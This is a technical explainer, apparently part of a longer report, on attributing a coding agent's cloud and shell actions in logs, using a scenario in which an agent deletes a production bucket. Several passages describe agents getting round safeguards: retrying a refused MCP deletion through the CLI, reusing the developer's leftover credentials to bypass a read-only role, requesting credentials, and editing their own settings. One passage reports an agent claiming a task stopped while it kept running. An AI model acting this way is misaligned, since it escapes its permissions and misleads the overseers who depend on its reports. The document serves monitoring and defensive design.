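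The server's name replaces the laptop's address and the client software in these fields, so the record no longer shows which machine the request started from. CloudTrail separately records the agent's earlier call to the MCP server. AWS's *Logging AWS MCP Server API calls using AWS CloudTrail* includes a sample of that record, which has its own `sourceIPAddress`, the tool call's parameters, the result and a session ID. The investigator would need both records to trace the deletion to the laptop. Neither sample includes the developer's instruction to the agent.

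If the agent connects to the server through OAuth, CloudTrail also logs the authorisation, including an ID for the client application. The requests that follow contain the ID of that sign-in session. An agent that signed in this way would have its own session instead of sharing Ana's, so responders could in principle revoke the agent's session while Ana continued to repair her database. They would not have this option if the agent reached the server with the credentials in Ana's `prod` profile.

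Ana's company would have missed much of this information because it was not logging data events. AWS says that requests from the managed MCP servers are data events, and the sample record of the tool call is one too. The agent's direct DeleteBucket request did appear in the log. If AWS's statement holds for every operation, the same deletion through the MCP server would have been reliably labeled but missing from the company's log.

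AWS says callers can't forge the context keys, because AWS adds them itself. That makes the keys much stronger evidence than a `userAgent` label, but they only show that a request went through a particular MCP server. AWS treats these requests as AI-driven, which will usually be right, since MCP servers exist to serve AI applications. But an ordinary script could also call the server, and its requests would have the same keys. The keys also don't identify the agent, so requests from Claude Code and Cursor through the same server have identical values.

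A company that runs its own MCP server doesn't get these keys. It can tag the server's sessions instead, but this works only if the agent has a separate session. AWS warns that a company using these tags has to trust that nobody has modified the server.

### Requests that bypass the label

AWS states that the keys don't apply when an agent uses the shell. AWS never sets `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` on requests from a command such as `aws s3 rm` or from a Python script that calls AWS directly, so a policy that denies deletions when the key is true doesn't block them. Ana's agent deleted the bucket this way, so the policy would not have stopped it.

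A strict policy may even make labels less common. Suppose an agent tries to delete a bucket through the MCP server and is refused. If it also has a shell, it will probably try the equivalent AWS CLI command, which would succeed and leave no label. It could do this without malice, since coding agents routinely try another method when the first one fails. AWS suggests removing general-purpose tools such as the shell from agents that should reach AWS only through MCP servers. This would prevent the workaround, but a coding agent without a shell can't do much of the work that developers want from it, such as running tests.

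Labels can also become less informative after the first request, because an AWS service sometimes has to make further requests to other services to complete a task. AWS's reference page defines the MCP keys for the request that the MCP server makes on the person's behalf, but it doesn't specify whether they remain when the receiving service makes its own request. An older key, `aws:CalledVia`, lists the services in such a chain, but only when they use the original person's credentials. The key is absent when a service uses its own role.

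A rule about labelled requests may not cover everything those requests trigger, so if a service can delete production data under its own role, the company needs to restrict that role directly. An unlabelled request from a service may also have begun with an agent, and investigators would have to trace it back through earlier records to find out.

### How much an unmarked request reveals

If people's requests never carry a certain label, any request that has it came from an agent. A request without the label could have come from a person or an agent, and how strongly the missing label suggests a person sent it depends on how often agents' requests go unlabeled.

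Suppose, for illustration, that agents send 40 percent of a company's requests, that 70 percent of the agents' requests have a label, and that no request from a person has one. Of every 100 requests, 40 come from agents, and 28 of those have a label. The other 12 have no label to distinguish them from the 60 that people sent. An investigator who picks an unlabeled request at random therefore has 12 chances in 72, or 1 in 6, of picking an agent's.

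The same calculation as a formula, with *a* for the agents' share of all requests and *m* for the share of agents' requests that have a label, is:

P(agent, if unmarked) = a(1 − m) ÷ [a(1 − m) + (1 − a)]

Small losses at each step multiply, so the figure of 70 percent is less pessimistic than it may seem. Suppose 95 percent of agents' requests come from agents that set a variable, the variable reaches the tool in 92 percent of those cases, and the tool copies it into the request in 80 percent of the cases where it arrives. The share of requests with a label is then 0.95 × 0.92 × 0.80, or about 70 percent.

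The table shows how the result changes with other figures.

| Agents' share of all requests | Agents' requests with a label | Chance that an unmarked request is an agent's |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 95% | 3% |
| 40% | 70% | 17% |
| 40% | 30% | 32% |
| 40% | 0% | 40% |
| 80% | 70% | 55% |

If agents take over more of a company's work while the share of their requests that have labels stays the same, a missing label becomes weaker evidence that a person sent the request. In the last row, most unlabelled requests come from agents, even though most agent requests have labels.

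A company-wide average can also mislead an investigator about a particular tool. The average of 70 percent might come from a Databricks tool that labels nearly all of its agents' requests and an AWS CLI that labels none. The earlier calculation, based on how many commands each had run, gave odds of 3 to 1 that Ana's agent rather than Ana had sent a given request. If an AWS request had no label and the team applied Bayes' rule with the company-wide average, it would multiply those odds by 0.3, the share of agents' requests without a label. The odds would fall to 0.9 to 1, and the probability that the agent sent the request would fall from 75 to 47 percent. But if the AWS CLI never adds a label, a missing label is equally likely whoever sent the request, and the odds should stay at 3 to 1.

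The assumption that people's requests never carry a label also needs checking, at least for labels set through environment variables. If 2 percent of people's requests inherited a label by accident, about 1 in 24 labeled requests in the original example would come from a person. That's a small error for usage statistics, but an investigator would have to consider it before blaming an agent for a single deletion.

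### Inference from behaviour

Behaviour might help classify the requests that labels miss, since the log records a time and an action for every request. An agent might make more lookups than a person before changing anything, or recover from errors in a characteristic order. If such habits were distinctive enough, a program could learn them from examples and estimate whether a person or an agent sent each new request. This would not require installing anything on the laptop or getting the makers of agents and tools to cooperate.

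Detecting an agent is easier when the observer can measure more. A website can run code in a visitor's browser and record mouse movements, scrolling and typing rhythm. A decoy server, set up to attract intruders, can also test a visitor by displaying an instruction that a language model is likely to follow and a person or simple script would ignore, then timing the response. Even very accurate results from a browser or a decoy wouldn't apply to CloudTrail, which records requests as they come and contains no mouse movements, keystrokes or answers to test questions.

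CloudTrail also lacks many details of the typed command. For example, an agent might prefer output that programs can read easily, but the AWS CLI formats output on the laptop after AWS has responded, so that choice never reaches AWS. Some of the behaviour in the log comes from the CLI rather than from whoever ran the command. When `aws s3 rb --force` deletes a thousand files in quick succession, it does so at the same speed whether Ana or an agent ran it.

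Speed is an unreliable clue for another reason. Developers write scripts that send requests much faster than anyone can type, so a rapid series shows automation but not necessarily an agent. An agent may also be slow, because it has to wait for the model after every command and, in Manual mode, for a person to approve some of them. The gap before an approved command partly reflects how long the developer took to read the approval prompt.

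Ana's case is also harder because she and her agent were working at the same time. A program that looks for habits usually needs a series of actions by one actor. A website can typically provide this because each visitor has a separate session, but CloudTrail's records of Ana's four commands and the agent's twelve are mixed together under one access key and one address. The team hopes to use the agent's habits to separate the two sets of commands, but it would have to separate them first to learn those habits. Database logs are better in this respect because they have separate session IDs.

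Training examples would also be hard to obtain. A company can most easily identify agents' requests when they carry labels, but labeled requests may not resemble the rest. An agent that uses the AWS MCP Server has different tools from one that writes shell commands, so its requests may follow a different pattern. The company could instead have developers use agents on set tasks and record who did what, but people and agents may behave differently in an exercise than during a real outage. A new model or a change to an agent's standing instructions could also alter the habits that the program had learned to recognize.

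Even a good classifier would make many mistakes on individual requests. Suppose agents sent 1 in 6 of 7,200 unmarked requests, the same ratio as before, so that 1,200 came from agents and 6,000 from people. A classifier that recognised 90 percent of the agents' requests and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the people's would flag 1,080 requests from agents and 300 from people, so 78 percent of its flags would be right. If it recognised only 60 percent of agents' requests and wrongly flagged 20 percent of people's when moved from staged tasks to real work, it would flag 720 requests from agents and 1,200 from people, and about 38 percent of its flags would be right.

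More data wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. A hundred requests from one session share a task and perhaps a single script, so they aren't independent evidence. If Ana works in a way that resembles an agent, the classifier may misjudge all of her requests for the same reason. Anyone who controls an agent can also change its pace or order of work, and a person who wants to look like an agent can do the same to some extent. A flag might help the team decide which sessions to examine first, but it would be poor evidence of whether Ana or her agent deleted the reports.

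## Giving the agent an identity of its own

If Ana's agent had its own credentials, AWS could authenticate the agent, and investigators wouldn't have to rely on labels or habits. The agent would still be working for Ana, so the company would also need to know whose authority it acted on. South recommends delegation instead of impersonation. With delegation, one credential names both the person and the agent.

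*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes a standard way to issue such credentials. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, published it as an extension of OAuth.

### How a delegated token works

A token is a piece of data that a program sends with a request to show what it may do. An authorization server issues tokens and typically signs them so that other systems can detect changes. Ana first signs in to this server and authorises the agent. She receives a token that represents her, which can include a `may_act` field identifying the agent as a party that may act for her. In one example from Jones and colleagues, this first token is meant only for the authorization server, so a program that held it could not use it directly on a production system.

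The agent's software then sends the server two tokens, a subject token that represents Ana and an actor token that represents the agent. The server checks both and decides, under the company's policy, whether to issue a new token that combines them. If the software leaves out the actor token, delegation is impossible and the server can issue only an impersonation token, which identifies Ana alone. For Ana's agent, the combined token might contain the following:

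```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://storage.example.com",
  "iat": 1791193200,
  "exp": 1791193500,
  "sub": "ana@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent/session-58" },
  "scope": "bucket:list bucket:delete"
}
```

`iss` is the issuer, and `aud` is the service that should accept the token. `iat` and `exp` are the times of issue and expiry, in seconds since the start of 1970. Here they are five minutes apart. `sub`, the subject, is Ana. `act`, the actor, is the agent session working for her, and `scope` lists what the token permits.

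The agent sends this token with its deletion request. The AWS CLI signs requests with AWS keys instead, so the example assumes a different storage service. That service checks the signature, the expiry time and the permissions, then writes a log entry:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Time | 09:41:31 |
| Action | DeleteBucket |
| Resource | customer-reports |
| Subject | ana@example.com |
| Actor | coding-agent/session-58 |
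| Result | Success |

If the database used the same system, Ana's lookup 24 seconds earlier would have a subject but no actor, because she was acting for herself. But the specification covers tokens and leaves logging to each service. A service that checked the `act` field but logged only the subject would record the same identity fields for Ana and her agent, so a company should test what its systems log.

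Separate tokens also make it easier to stop the agent. Responders could stop the server from issuing more tokens to session 58, and the agent would lose access within five minutes while Ana kept hers. Cancelling Ana's token would not necessarily stop the agent, because the exchange creates no lasting link between the old tokens and the new one.

If the agent starts a sub-agent, the server can put one `act` field inside another. The outer field identifies the sub-agent and the inner one its parent, so a log can show the whole chain. Jones and colleagues require services to ignore earlier actors when deciding on access. A sub-agent with wider permissions than its parent could therefore do things that the parent could not, unless the server narrows the token's scope when issuing it.

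### Combining the person's and the agent's permissions

A service that receives a delegated token has two identities to check. The safest rule is to allow only what both of them may do:

effective permissions = person's permissions ∩ agent's permissions

The symbol ∩ means the intersection, or everything that appears in both sets. Suppose Ana may read and delete storage buckets. The agent may read buckets too, and it may also read payroll files because the finance team uses it. Under this rule, the agent can read buckets while it works for Ana, but it can't delete them or open payroll files.

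If the service checked only Ana's permissions, the agent could delete the reports, and if it checked only the agent's, Ana could ask the agent for payroll files she isn't allowed to see. Security researchers call the second mistake the confused deputy problem. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* as an intermediary acting with authority that the original requester may not have. They argue that agents bring the problem back because the user, the program that chooses the action, the holder of the credential and the service may all be separate.

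Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends the intersection for agents that do a task for one person, in the Help Net Security interview *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*. An agent that sorts support tickets for a whole company belongs to no single employee, so he would let it run under its own identity alone, with permission to read the queue and change only routing and labels.

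The intersection doesn't prevent a mistake that both parties have permission to make. The example token allowed the deletion because its scope included `bucket:delete`, although Ana had asked only for an explanation. A read-only token would have been enough, but somebody has to choose the scope before the agent starts, when neither Ana nor the agent knows what the investigation will require. South identifies this as a conflict between approving a flexible agent's access in advance and giving it the least access it needs. For infrastructure work, Thakker would let the agent propose a change under one permission and require a second permission, with the usual review, to apply it.

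### Separate roles in AWS

A company can build a similar arrangement from AWS roles. AWS recommends creating roles specifically for agents, with fewer permissions than the equivalent roles for people. A program takes on a role by sending an AssumeRole request to AWS's Security Token Service, which returns temporary credentials. For Ana's agent, the request might contain these settings:

| Setting | Example | Purpose |
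|---|---|---|
| Role | agent-investigator | Sets the most the agent may do |
| Session name | ana-agent-58 | Identifies this session in later records |
| Source identity | ana | Identifies the person behind the session |
| Session tag | AccessType = AI | Lets policies treat the session as an agent's |
| Session policy | ReadOnlyAccess | Narrows the role for this session |

CloudTrail records for the agent's requests would then have an `arn` ending in `assumed-role/agent-investigator/ana-agent-58`, while Ana's end in `assumed-role/prod-admin/ana`. The session tags appear in the record of the AssumeRole request, and investigators use the session name to connect that record to the agent's later actions. This works best when every session has a different name. AWS's sample code uses the fixed name `mcp-server-session`, which would not distinguish between two agents running it.

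The program that sends the AssumeRole request chooses the session name and tags, so a company that needs a more reliable identifier should also require a source identity.

A session policy can remove permissions from a role but never add any. Security teams can also attach a permissions boundary, which limits what a role may do even if someone later gives it too much. AWS takes the intersection of the role's permissions with each of these limits, but does not include Ana's own permissions. Once she assumes the agent role, the session can do whatever that role allows, including things her usual role does not. A company that wants the intersection of the person's and the agent's permissions must either keep each agent role narrower than the roles of everyone who may use it, or have the program that calls AssumeRole supply a session policy that matches the person's permissions.

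With the read-only policy in the table, AWS would have refused the deletion. But the log might not show the refusal, because the agent's command tries to delete the files first, and Ana's company does not log file deletions, successful or not.

Developers of custom agents can request a different session policy for each tool the agent uses. Users of Claude Code and similar products can't change how the agent behaves while it runs, so AWS advises them to select an agent role in the configuration beforehand. AWS acknowledges that this depends on the developer's cooperation. A permission boundary on Ana's own role would work without that cooperation, but it would restrict Ana as much as the agent.

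### Brokers that hold the credential

A broker is a program that sits between the agent and the production system, holds the credential, makes the call and writes a log. It may be a general gateway or an MCP server. If Ana's agent asked a broker to delete the bucket, the broker would authenticate the agent, check the company's policy, get a short-lived credential and send the request to AWS. It would then record the session, the person, the request and the result. The agent never receives the credential, so it can't copy it into a file or use it for a different call.

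Stacklok's *MCP vs CLI Tools* compares command-line and MCP access using a database as an example. A command-line agent runs psql with a password from an environment variable or a file, and it can send any statement the account permits. With an MCP server, the agent calls a tool named `query_user` and supplies a user's number. The server holds the password and runs the query, so an agent limited to that tool can't empty the table. Stacklok, which sells software for running MCP servers, says this produces an audit trail that identifies the agent and the person it is acting for.

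That trail is in the broker's log, and the production log may become less informative. The server in Stacklok's example connects through a service account, so PostgreSQL would log the same user name for every query, no matter which agent or person requested it. Before the change, the database log might at least have included Ana's name. Thakker likewise warns that one shared credential behind a broker makes every agent look the same.

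A company can avoid this by having the broker obtain a separate credential for each agent session. Where that is impractical, the broker could put the session's identifier in the application name, which PostgreSQL can log. This label would be more trustworthy than one set by the agent's own psql, as long as only the broker can connect to the database. South notes that MCP does not yet fully standardise how a server authenticates to the system behind it, so a company has to check how each server does this.

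Shared credentials are only one of the failures that Thakker described to Help Net Security. A broker that attaches credentials to any request is itself a confused deputy. If hidden instructions in a file led the agent to request a deletion, the broker would carry it out. Some brokers forward the caller's token to the next system, which gives an attacker another place to steal it. A credential store on the same machine as the agent may only move the secret from one readable place to another.

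The broker also has to identify the agent that is calling. Oswal and Cadeddu warn that if the broker reads the agent's name from a header, the agent can choose its own identity. In their system, the platform examines the running program and issues it a credential that lasts for minutes. The broker then reads the identity from the authenticated connection. It checks a kill switch before every action, so responders can stop one agent without locking out its user.

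The paper acknowledges the drawbacks of using a broker. Every request has to wait for the broker, every agent workload needs a helper program to handle its identity, and if the broker fails, every request is refused. If that happened during an outage, Ana would lose her agent when she most needed help, and she might be tempted to give the agent her own login.

### The dispute over CLIs and MCP servers

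Developers disagree about whether agents should use MCP servers. According to Stacklok, a post titled "MCP is dead. Long live the CLI" drew wide attention on Hacker News in late February 2026. It argued that models had become good enough to work directly with a shell and a tool's documentation.

Gradient Flow's *What happens when your agent can touch money* sets out the case for CLIs. Models are trained on large numbers of shell scripts, so they can already use tools such as git and kubectl. An agent can also pipe the output of one command into another, filtering thousands of log lines before any reach the model. Stacklok favours MCP for most company use, but adds that a developer can read and rerun a shell command, which makes mistakes easier to investigate.

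The cost argument concerns tokens in a different sense, the units of text that a model processes and customers pay for. Many MCP applications load the description of every tool at the start of a session. Stacklok reports that the descriptions of the 43 tools on GitHub's server take up 17,600 tokens, while asking git for help takes about 80. It also cites a test in which the company Scalekit put the cost of 10,000 GitHub operations at $3.20 through a CLI and $55.20 through MCP.

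Newer software loads a tool's description only when the agent needs it. Stacklok says its version cuts tokens per request by 60 to 85 percent. If the whole cost in Scalekit's test fell by the same proportion, MCP would cost about $8 to $22, still 2.6 to 6.9 times as much as the CLI. This is a rough estimate because Scalekit did not test Stacklok's software.

MCP's supporters put more weight on security. A remote server can keep credentials away from the agent, ask each user for permission separately, and record every call as a named tool with defined inputs. Stacklok suggests that a CLI is acceptable when the agent acts for one developer, who is then the only person at risk, and that MCP is necessary when it acts for other people. Ana's case shows a problem with this test, since her agent acted only for her but destroyed customers' reports. Gradient Flow's advice fits her case better. It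 recommends choosing the interface according to the authority the agent receives and taking more care whenever the agent can change production.

Much of the security argument is about where the credential is kept, and a company can decide that separately from which interface the agent uses. An MCP server that runs on Ana's laptop with keys from a local file leaves those keys within the agent's reach. Even on the command line, an agent can use the AWS CLI with its own restricted role, or a tool that sends requests through a broker.

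The advantage in record-keeping also depends on the tools. When an agent uses the AWS CLI, CloudTrail already records the action and its inputs in separate fields, but not the agent's identity. An MCP tool that accepts any database statement gives the agent nearly as much freedom as psql. The benefit comes from narrow tools and separate credentials, and a company that adopts MCP without them takes on extra work for little security.

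### Keeping the agent away from the person's login

Suppose Ana's company gives the agent a read-only role and makes that role the default in the agent's window. The agent tries to delete the bucket, and AWS refuses. But Ana's `prod` profile is still on the laptop, so the agent reruns the command with `--profile prod`. The deletion succeeds, and CloudTrail logs it under Ana's role. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warn that agents may find leftover credentials and use them to gain more access, even when their own permissions are strict.

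The new identity could then mislead investigators into assuming that any record without the agent's role is Ana's. Suppose the agent uses its own role for 90 percent of its requests and Ana's login for the rest, while Ana always uses her own login. Before investigators check the role, the odds that the agent sent a given request are 3 to 1. If the record shows Ana's role, the odds fall to a tenth of that, 0.3 to 1, which is a 23 percent chance that the agent sent it. The chance falls to zero only if the agent cannot use her login.

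Giving the agent its own role can still leave Ana's login exposed. The AWS CLI needs existing credentials to call AssumeRole, and if the agent's profile uses Ana's login for this, the agent has to be able to read that login. A program the agent can't control should make the call instead and give the agent only the role's restricted credentials.

One way to separate the agent from Ana is to run it under its own operating-system account, such as `ana-agent`. File permissions then stop it from opening files that only Ana may read, including her AWS credentials. Ana has to share the project folder between the accounts and may have to install some tools twice. She must also start the agent without passing on her environment variables or access to her SSH agent. If the agent's account can gain administrator rights without a password, the agent can still read her files.

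A container gives programs their own view of the file system, which includes only the folders the developer shares. Fisher and Galluzzo suggest a tightly controlled container for local agents. Thakker would limit the agent to one code repository in a disposable environment that holds no credentials, and have a broker handle anything that needs them. Project Navi, a company that sent comments to NIST, proposes separate containers for the agent, the broker and the program that carries out privileged actions.

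Containers take work to maintain, and shortcuts can expose the credentials they are meant to protect. If a build fails because a file is missing, Ana might share her whole home folder with the container, including her credentials. Giving the agent control of the container software is just as risky, because the agent could start a new container with that folder attached.

Removing stored credentials leaves fewer for the agent to find. Ana could sign out after each production task, but she would have to log in more often and some scripts would stop working. Signing out between tasks also would not have protected the bucket, because she was using production while her agent ran. Doing her production work on a second machine would have protected it, though few developers would want to do that during an outage.

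Some credentials work only for a program that can prove it holds a matching key. Thakker recommends tying a token to the machine or container that requested it, so that a stolen copy is useless elsewhere. Tying Ana's token to her laptop would do little against an agent on the same laptop that can use the same key. The agent could also ask her for access. MCP lets a program request information from the user, and Fisher and Galluzzo warn that a program could use this to request credentials. If Ana pasted in a key to get past a refusal, the agent would be impersonating her again.

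The separation also has to prevent the person from acting as the agent. If Ana administers her own laptop, she can open a shell as `ana-agent` and delete the bucket, and the log will record the deletion under the agent's role. For an insider investigation to rely on that record, the agent's credential would need to be somewhere she can't reach, such as in a broker on a company server. Even then, she could tell the agent to delete the bucket, and investigators would need to see her instructions to know that she had.

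### The state of the standards

The token exchange specification is an IETF Proposed Standard, the first formal stage of an approved standard, but it predates coding agents and leaves many choices open. McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications do not define a consistent way to represent a delegated actor across token types, or to classify what type of entity the actor is. Two services could therefore both support the `act` field and still record the same agent differently. McGuinness's proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit and that has no official standing.

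IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, another draft, would have added a field identifying the agent to the consent request. Ana would then authorise a particular agent, and the server would authenticate that agent before issuing a token. Dissanayaka and Senarath (2025) submitted the last version in August 2025, and it expired in February 2026. Newer proposals address some of the same problems. For example, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) combines several OAuth extensions to handle evidence of consent and chains of agents.

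*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to apply existing standards to agents and where gaps remain, without defining a new protocol. The IETF's working group on workload identity, which deals with how running programs identify themselves to one another, has adopted the draft. By September 2026, a working-group version called `draft-ietf-wimse-aims` had replaced the original. Adoption means the group has agreed to develop the text, which may still change considerably before the IETF approves it.

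NIST began its own work in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The work belongs to its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercially available products. Identiverse's conference announcement, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports more than 600 formal responses to the paper and mentions a planned demonstration project.

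NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still describes the project as only a potential one. The page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI". The centre has published a summary of the comments and accepts feedback on a rolling basis, but it has not yet decided the project's scope or whether to build a demonstration.

In their article for NIST, Fisher and Galluzzo, who co-wrote the concept paper, want agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the user or system that operates them. They think OAuth and existing standards for program identity are enough for companies to start with. Agents on laptops are harder because a company can't easily keep a central register of them, and Fisher and Galluzzo say specialists have not yet agreed on a standard way to deploy agents.

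## Records made on the developer's machine

As long as agents on laptops use their owners' logins, the best evidence for telling Ana's commands from her agent's is on her laptop. Several programs there can make a record when a command runs. The table lists the main kinds of record, assuming ordinary settings.

| Record | What writes it | Leaves the laptop by default? | Who can turn it off |
|---|---|---|---|
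| Shell history | The shell | No | The developer |
| Transcript | The agent's software | No | The developer |
| Telemetry | The agent's software | No | The developer, unless the company locks the settings |
| Hook records | A program that the agent's software runs | Depends on the program | The developer, unless the company locks the settings |
| Process records | Endpoint detection software | Usually | Usually only the security team |
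| Kernel trace | A tracing tool in the operating system | No | Anyone with administrator rights |

### Shell history

Bash and zsh, two common shells, keep a history file of the commands a person types so that she can find and reuse them later. The file contains the text of each command and sometimes the time it ran, but not its output.

An agent's commands usually don't appear in the developer's shell history, because agents typically run each command in a non-interactive shell, and bash and zsh save history only for interactive ones. Ana's history would therefore contain her database lookup but not the agent's `aws s3 rb` command.

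The deletion command is missing from the history file, which is evidence that Ana didn't type it. Suppose the file records 90 percent of the commands she types and none of the agent's. The command is then ten times as likely to be missing if the agent ran it, so the odds that the agent ran it rise from 3:1 to 30:1, a probability of about 97 percent.

That calculation assumes nobody has edited the file. Ana can delete a line or stop the shell from saving history. She can also lose recent commands by accident if a window crashes, because bash normally writes them to disk only when the session ends. In an insider investigation, a missing line would be much weaker evidence, since someone who deleted the reports on purpose might well remove the line too.

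### The agent's transcript

Claude Code saves a transcript of each session in the `.claude` folder in the developer's home directory. If Ana's agent is Claude Code, the transcript contains her question about the failed job, the agent's dozen commands and their output, and the model's message identifying the old reports as the cause. It would also contain any request from Ana to delete the bucket, whereas CloudTrail doesn't record her instructions to the agent.

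The commands in a transcript are better evidence than the model's explanations. The agent's software runs the command in the tool call, so an unaltered transcript is a good guide to what ran. An explanation is text the model generated, and it may not describe what led to the decision.

A transcript covers only what passes through the agent, so it omits Ana's commands in the second window. If the agent runs a Python script, the transcript contains the command and whatever the script printed, but not the individual requests the script sent to AWS.

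By default, Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*. The cleanup runs in the background while someone is using Claude Code, so old transcripts stay on a laptop if nobody starts it there. Responders to an older incident should copy the transcripts before anyone opens a new session. A company can set a different retention period on all its machines, but a developer can still delete the files by hand.

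The transcript stays on the laptop, but the agent sends much of the same text to the model's provider with each request. The company may be able to get a copy of that text from the provider, depending on its contract and how long the provider keeps the data.

### Telemetry from the agent

Claude Code and Codex can also send records of their activity to a server that the company chooses. Both use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting such data from software. Anthropic describes Claude Code's export as opt-in, and *Codex Telemetry*, a Codex documentation page, states that exporters are off by default.

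Claude Code would produce several events around the deletion of Ana's bucket:

| Event | Contents by default | Contents the company can add |
|---|---|---|
| `user_prompt` | Length of Ana's prompt | Text of the prompt |
| `tool_decision` | Tool name, acceptance or rejection, source of the decision | Full command |
| `tool_result` | Success or failure, duration, size of input and output | Full command, error message |
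| `assistant_response` | Length of the model's reply | Text of the reply |

By default, the company would learn that the agent ran a shell command and that it succeeded, but not that the command was `aws s3 rb`. Administrators have to turn on the `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` setting to collect the command.

CloudTrail also has no information about approval, but the source of the decision provides some. If Ana had answered "Yes" to a prompt for this one command, the source would be `user_temporary`. Her standing rule produces `config` instead, so the team would know that she did not approve the deletion individually. But Claude Code also uses `config` for company policies, command-line options and decisions that follow from the permission mode, and the event doesn't show whether the decision came from her rule or one of these.

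If a company requires a person to approve every production deletion, but none of its records contain the source of approval, an auditor can't determine whether anyone broke the rule, regardless of how many other events the company has logged. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls such a rule undecidable from the record.

Each event normally contains the developer's own Claude account, because Claude Code has no separate account for the agent. This is less of a problem than in CloudTrail because Claude Code produces these events only for its own activity, so an event for a shell command shows that the command went through Claude Code. If a company uses the model through Amazon Bedrock or another cloud platform, the events contain an installation identifier and a session ID instead of an account, and the company has to add the developer's name itself.

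Codex has similar events. *Codex CLI Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) lists one for the start of a conversation, which includes the approval policy and sandbox settings, and others for tool decisions and results. Codex removes the text of prompts by default, but its tool result events include an excerpt of the output. OpenAI says in *Running Codex safely* that it keeps telemetry from its own use of Codex to audit what the agent did.

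Administrators can lock which server receives Claude Code's events, but a developer can still turn the events off unless the company also locks the setting that selects the exporter. A settings file in a code repository can also turn them off if no higher-priority source sets that option. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, Claude Code sends events every five seconds by default, so a crash could destroy the most recent events before they leave the laptop.

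### Hooks

A hook is a program that the agent's software runs at a chosen point, such as before or after a tool call. A hook that runs beforehand receives the proposed command and can record or block it. In an example from OpenAI, Codex runs one Python script before each shell command and another afterwards, and each script has 30 seconds to finish.

A company can use hooks to record details that the standard telemetry leaves out, such as which AWS profile was active. A hook could also have blocked `aws s3 rb` whenever that profile was `prod`, which would have saved Ana's bucket. Endor Labs, a software security company, offers hooks for Codex that report every session, prompt, shell command, file change and MCP tool call. These hooks also run checks on the laptop to compare each action with the customer's policies before it happens.

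Ana can remove a hook that she set up herself. Administrators can prevent this in OpenAI's Codex by defining hooks in a central requirements file, and they can also lock features that users could otherwise turn off. Claude Code has a setting that allows only the company's hooks to run. Where these settings are stored matters because Li and colleagues found that Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI could each write to their own settings file in the mode that skips approvals. The researchers did not test whether the products then applied the changes.

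Like telemetry, a hook captures the tool call but not everything the call causes. If the agent runs a script that deletes a bucket, the hook receives the script's name but no record of the deletion. A hook can also fail without blocking the command. Claude Code counts these failures in its telemetry, so a company can tell that some hook records may be missing.

### Process ancestry

Endpoint detection software records activity on a laptop and usually sends the records to a central server. For each program that starts, it typically records the time, the user account, the full command, the process ID (a number the operating system gives each running program, or process) and the ID of the parent process that started it.

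By following the parents upwards, an investigator can reconstruct the process ancestry of any command. Ana's two windows might produce this tree, with process IDs in brackets:

```
Terminal (410)
├── zsh (502)                                   first window
│   └── claude (611)
│       └── zsh (734)
│           └── aws s3 rb ... --force (735)     started 09:41:22
└── zsh (503)                                   second window
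    └── aws rds describe-db-instances (729)     started 09:41:06
```

The shell in Ana's first window started Claude Code, which started another shell, which ran `aws s3 rb`. The shell in her second window started the database lookup directly. AWS never receives these parent-process records, so CloudTrail can't distinguish the two commands.

Some shells replace themselves with the command they run instead of starting a new process, so the second `zsh` might be missing from the tree. The AWS CLI would still have Claude Code as an ancestor.

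Process records contain neither Ana's prompt nor the command's output. They also omit commands the shell runs itself, such as changing folders, because these don't start a new program. The team still needs the transcript to find out why the agent deleted the bucket.

### When ancestry breaks

A background job can outlive the process that started it. When the parent exits, the operating system assigns the job a new parent, often process 1, the first process to start on the machine. Someone who lists the running programs then won't find the agent among the job's ancestors. Endpoint software that recorded the start of the job will still have a record of the original parent, so the company needs to collect these records continuously, not just after an incident.

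When Li and colleagues told Claude Code to stop a background task, it reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running under process 1. Codex CLI stopped its task correctly, while Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping one. Responders should therefore check the process itself before assuming that an agent's command has ended.

A scheduled task breaks the chain more completely. If an agent sets up a nightly cleanup, the operating system's scheduler starts the job and appears as its parent. The investigator has to look for the earlier command or file change that created the schedule. The chain also breaks in a similar way when an agent uses a program that is already running, such as container software, to start another. Over SSH, the chain on the laptop ends with the SSH program, and a separate chain begins on the remote machine.

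Ancestry can also mislead when it is complete. If the agent writes a cleanup script and Ana runs it the next day, the script descends from her shell, although the agent wrote the command that deletes the data. Conversely, Claude Code lets a person run a shell command by typing an exclamation mark before it at Claude Code's prompt. Claude Code would be an ancestor of that command even though Ana typed it. If the agent is built into a code editor, the person's terminal and the agent's may both descend from the editor, which makes their commands harder to tell apart.

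The operating system reuses process IDs, so an investigator should match a process's start time as well as its ID. Otherwise, a command run in the afternoon might appear to have a parent process that ended that morning.

### Kernel-level tracing

The kernel is the core of the operating system. A program has to make a request to the kernel, known as a system call, to open a file, start another program or connect to a network address. On Linux, administrators can record these calls with auditd or with eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel. Windows and macOS have their own interfaces for recording this kind of activity.

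A kernel trace could show that process 735 opened Ana's credentials file and then connected to an AWS address. It could show the same for a Python script that called AWS without the AWS CLI, a call that the transcript and hooks might miss. The AWS CLI encrypts its requests before sending them, though, so a trace of connections would show the address and the amount of data but not that a request deleted a bucket.

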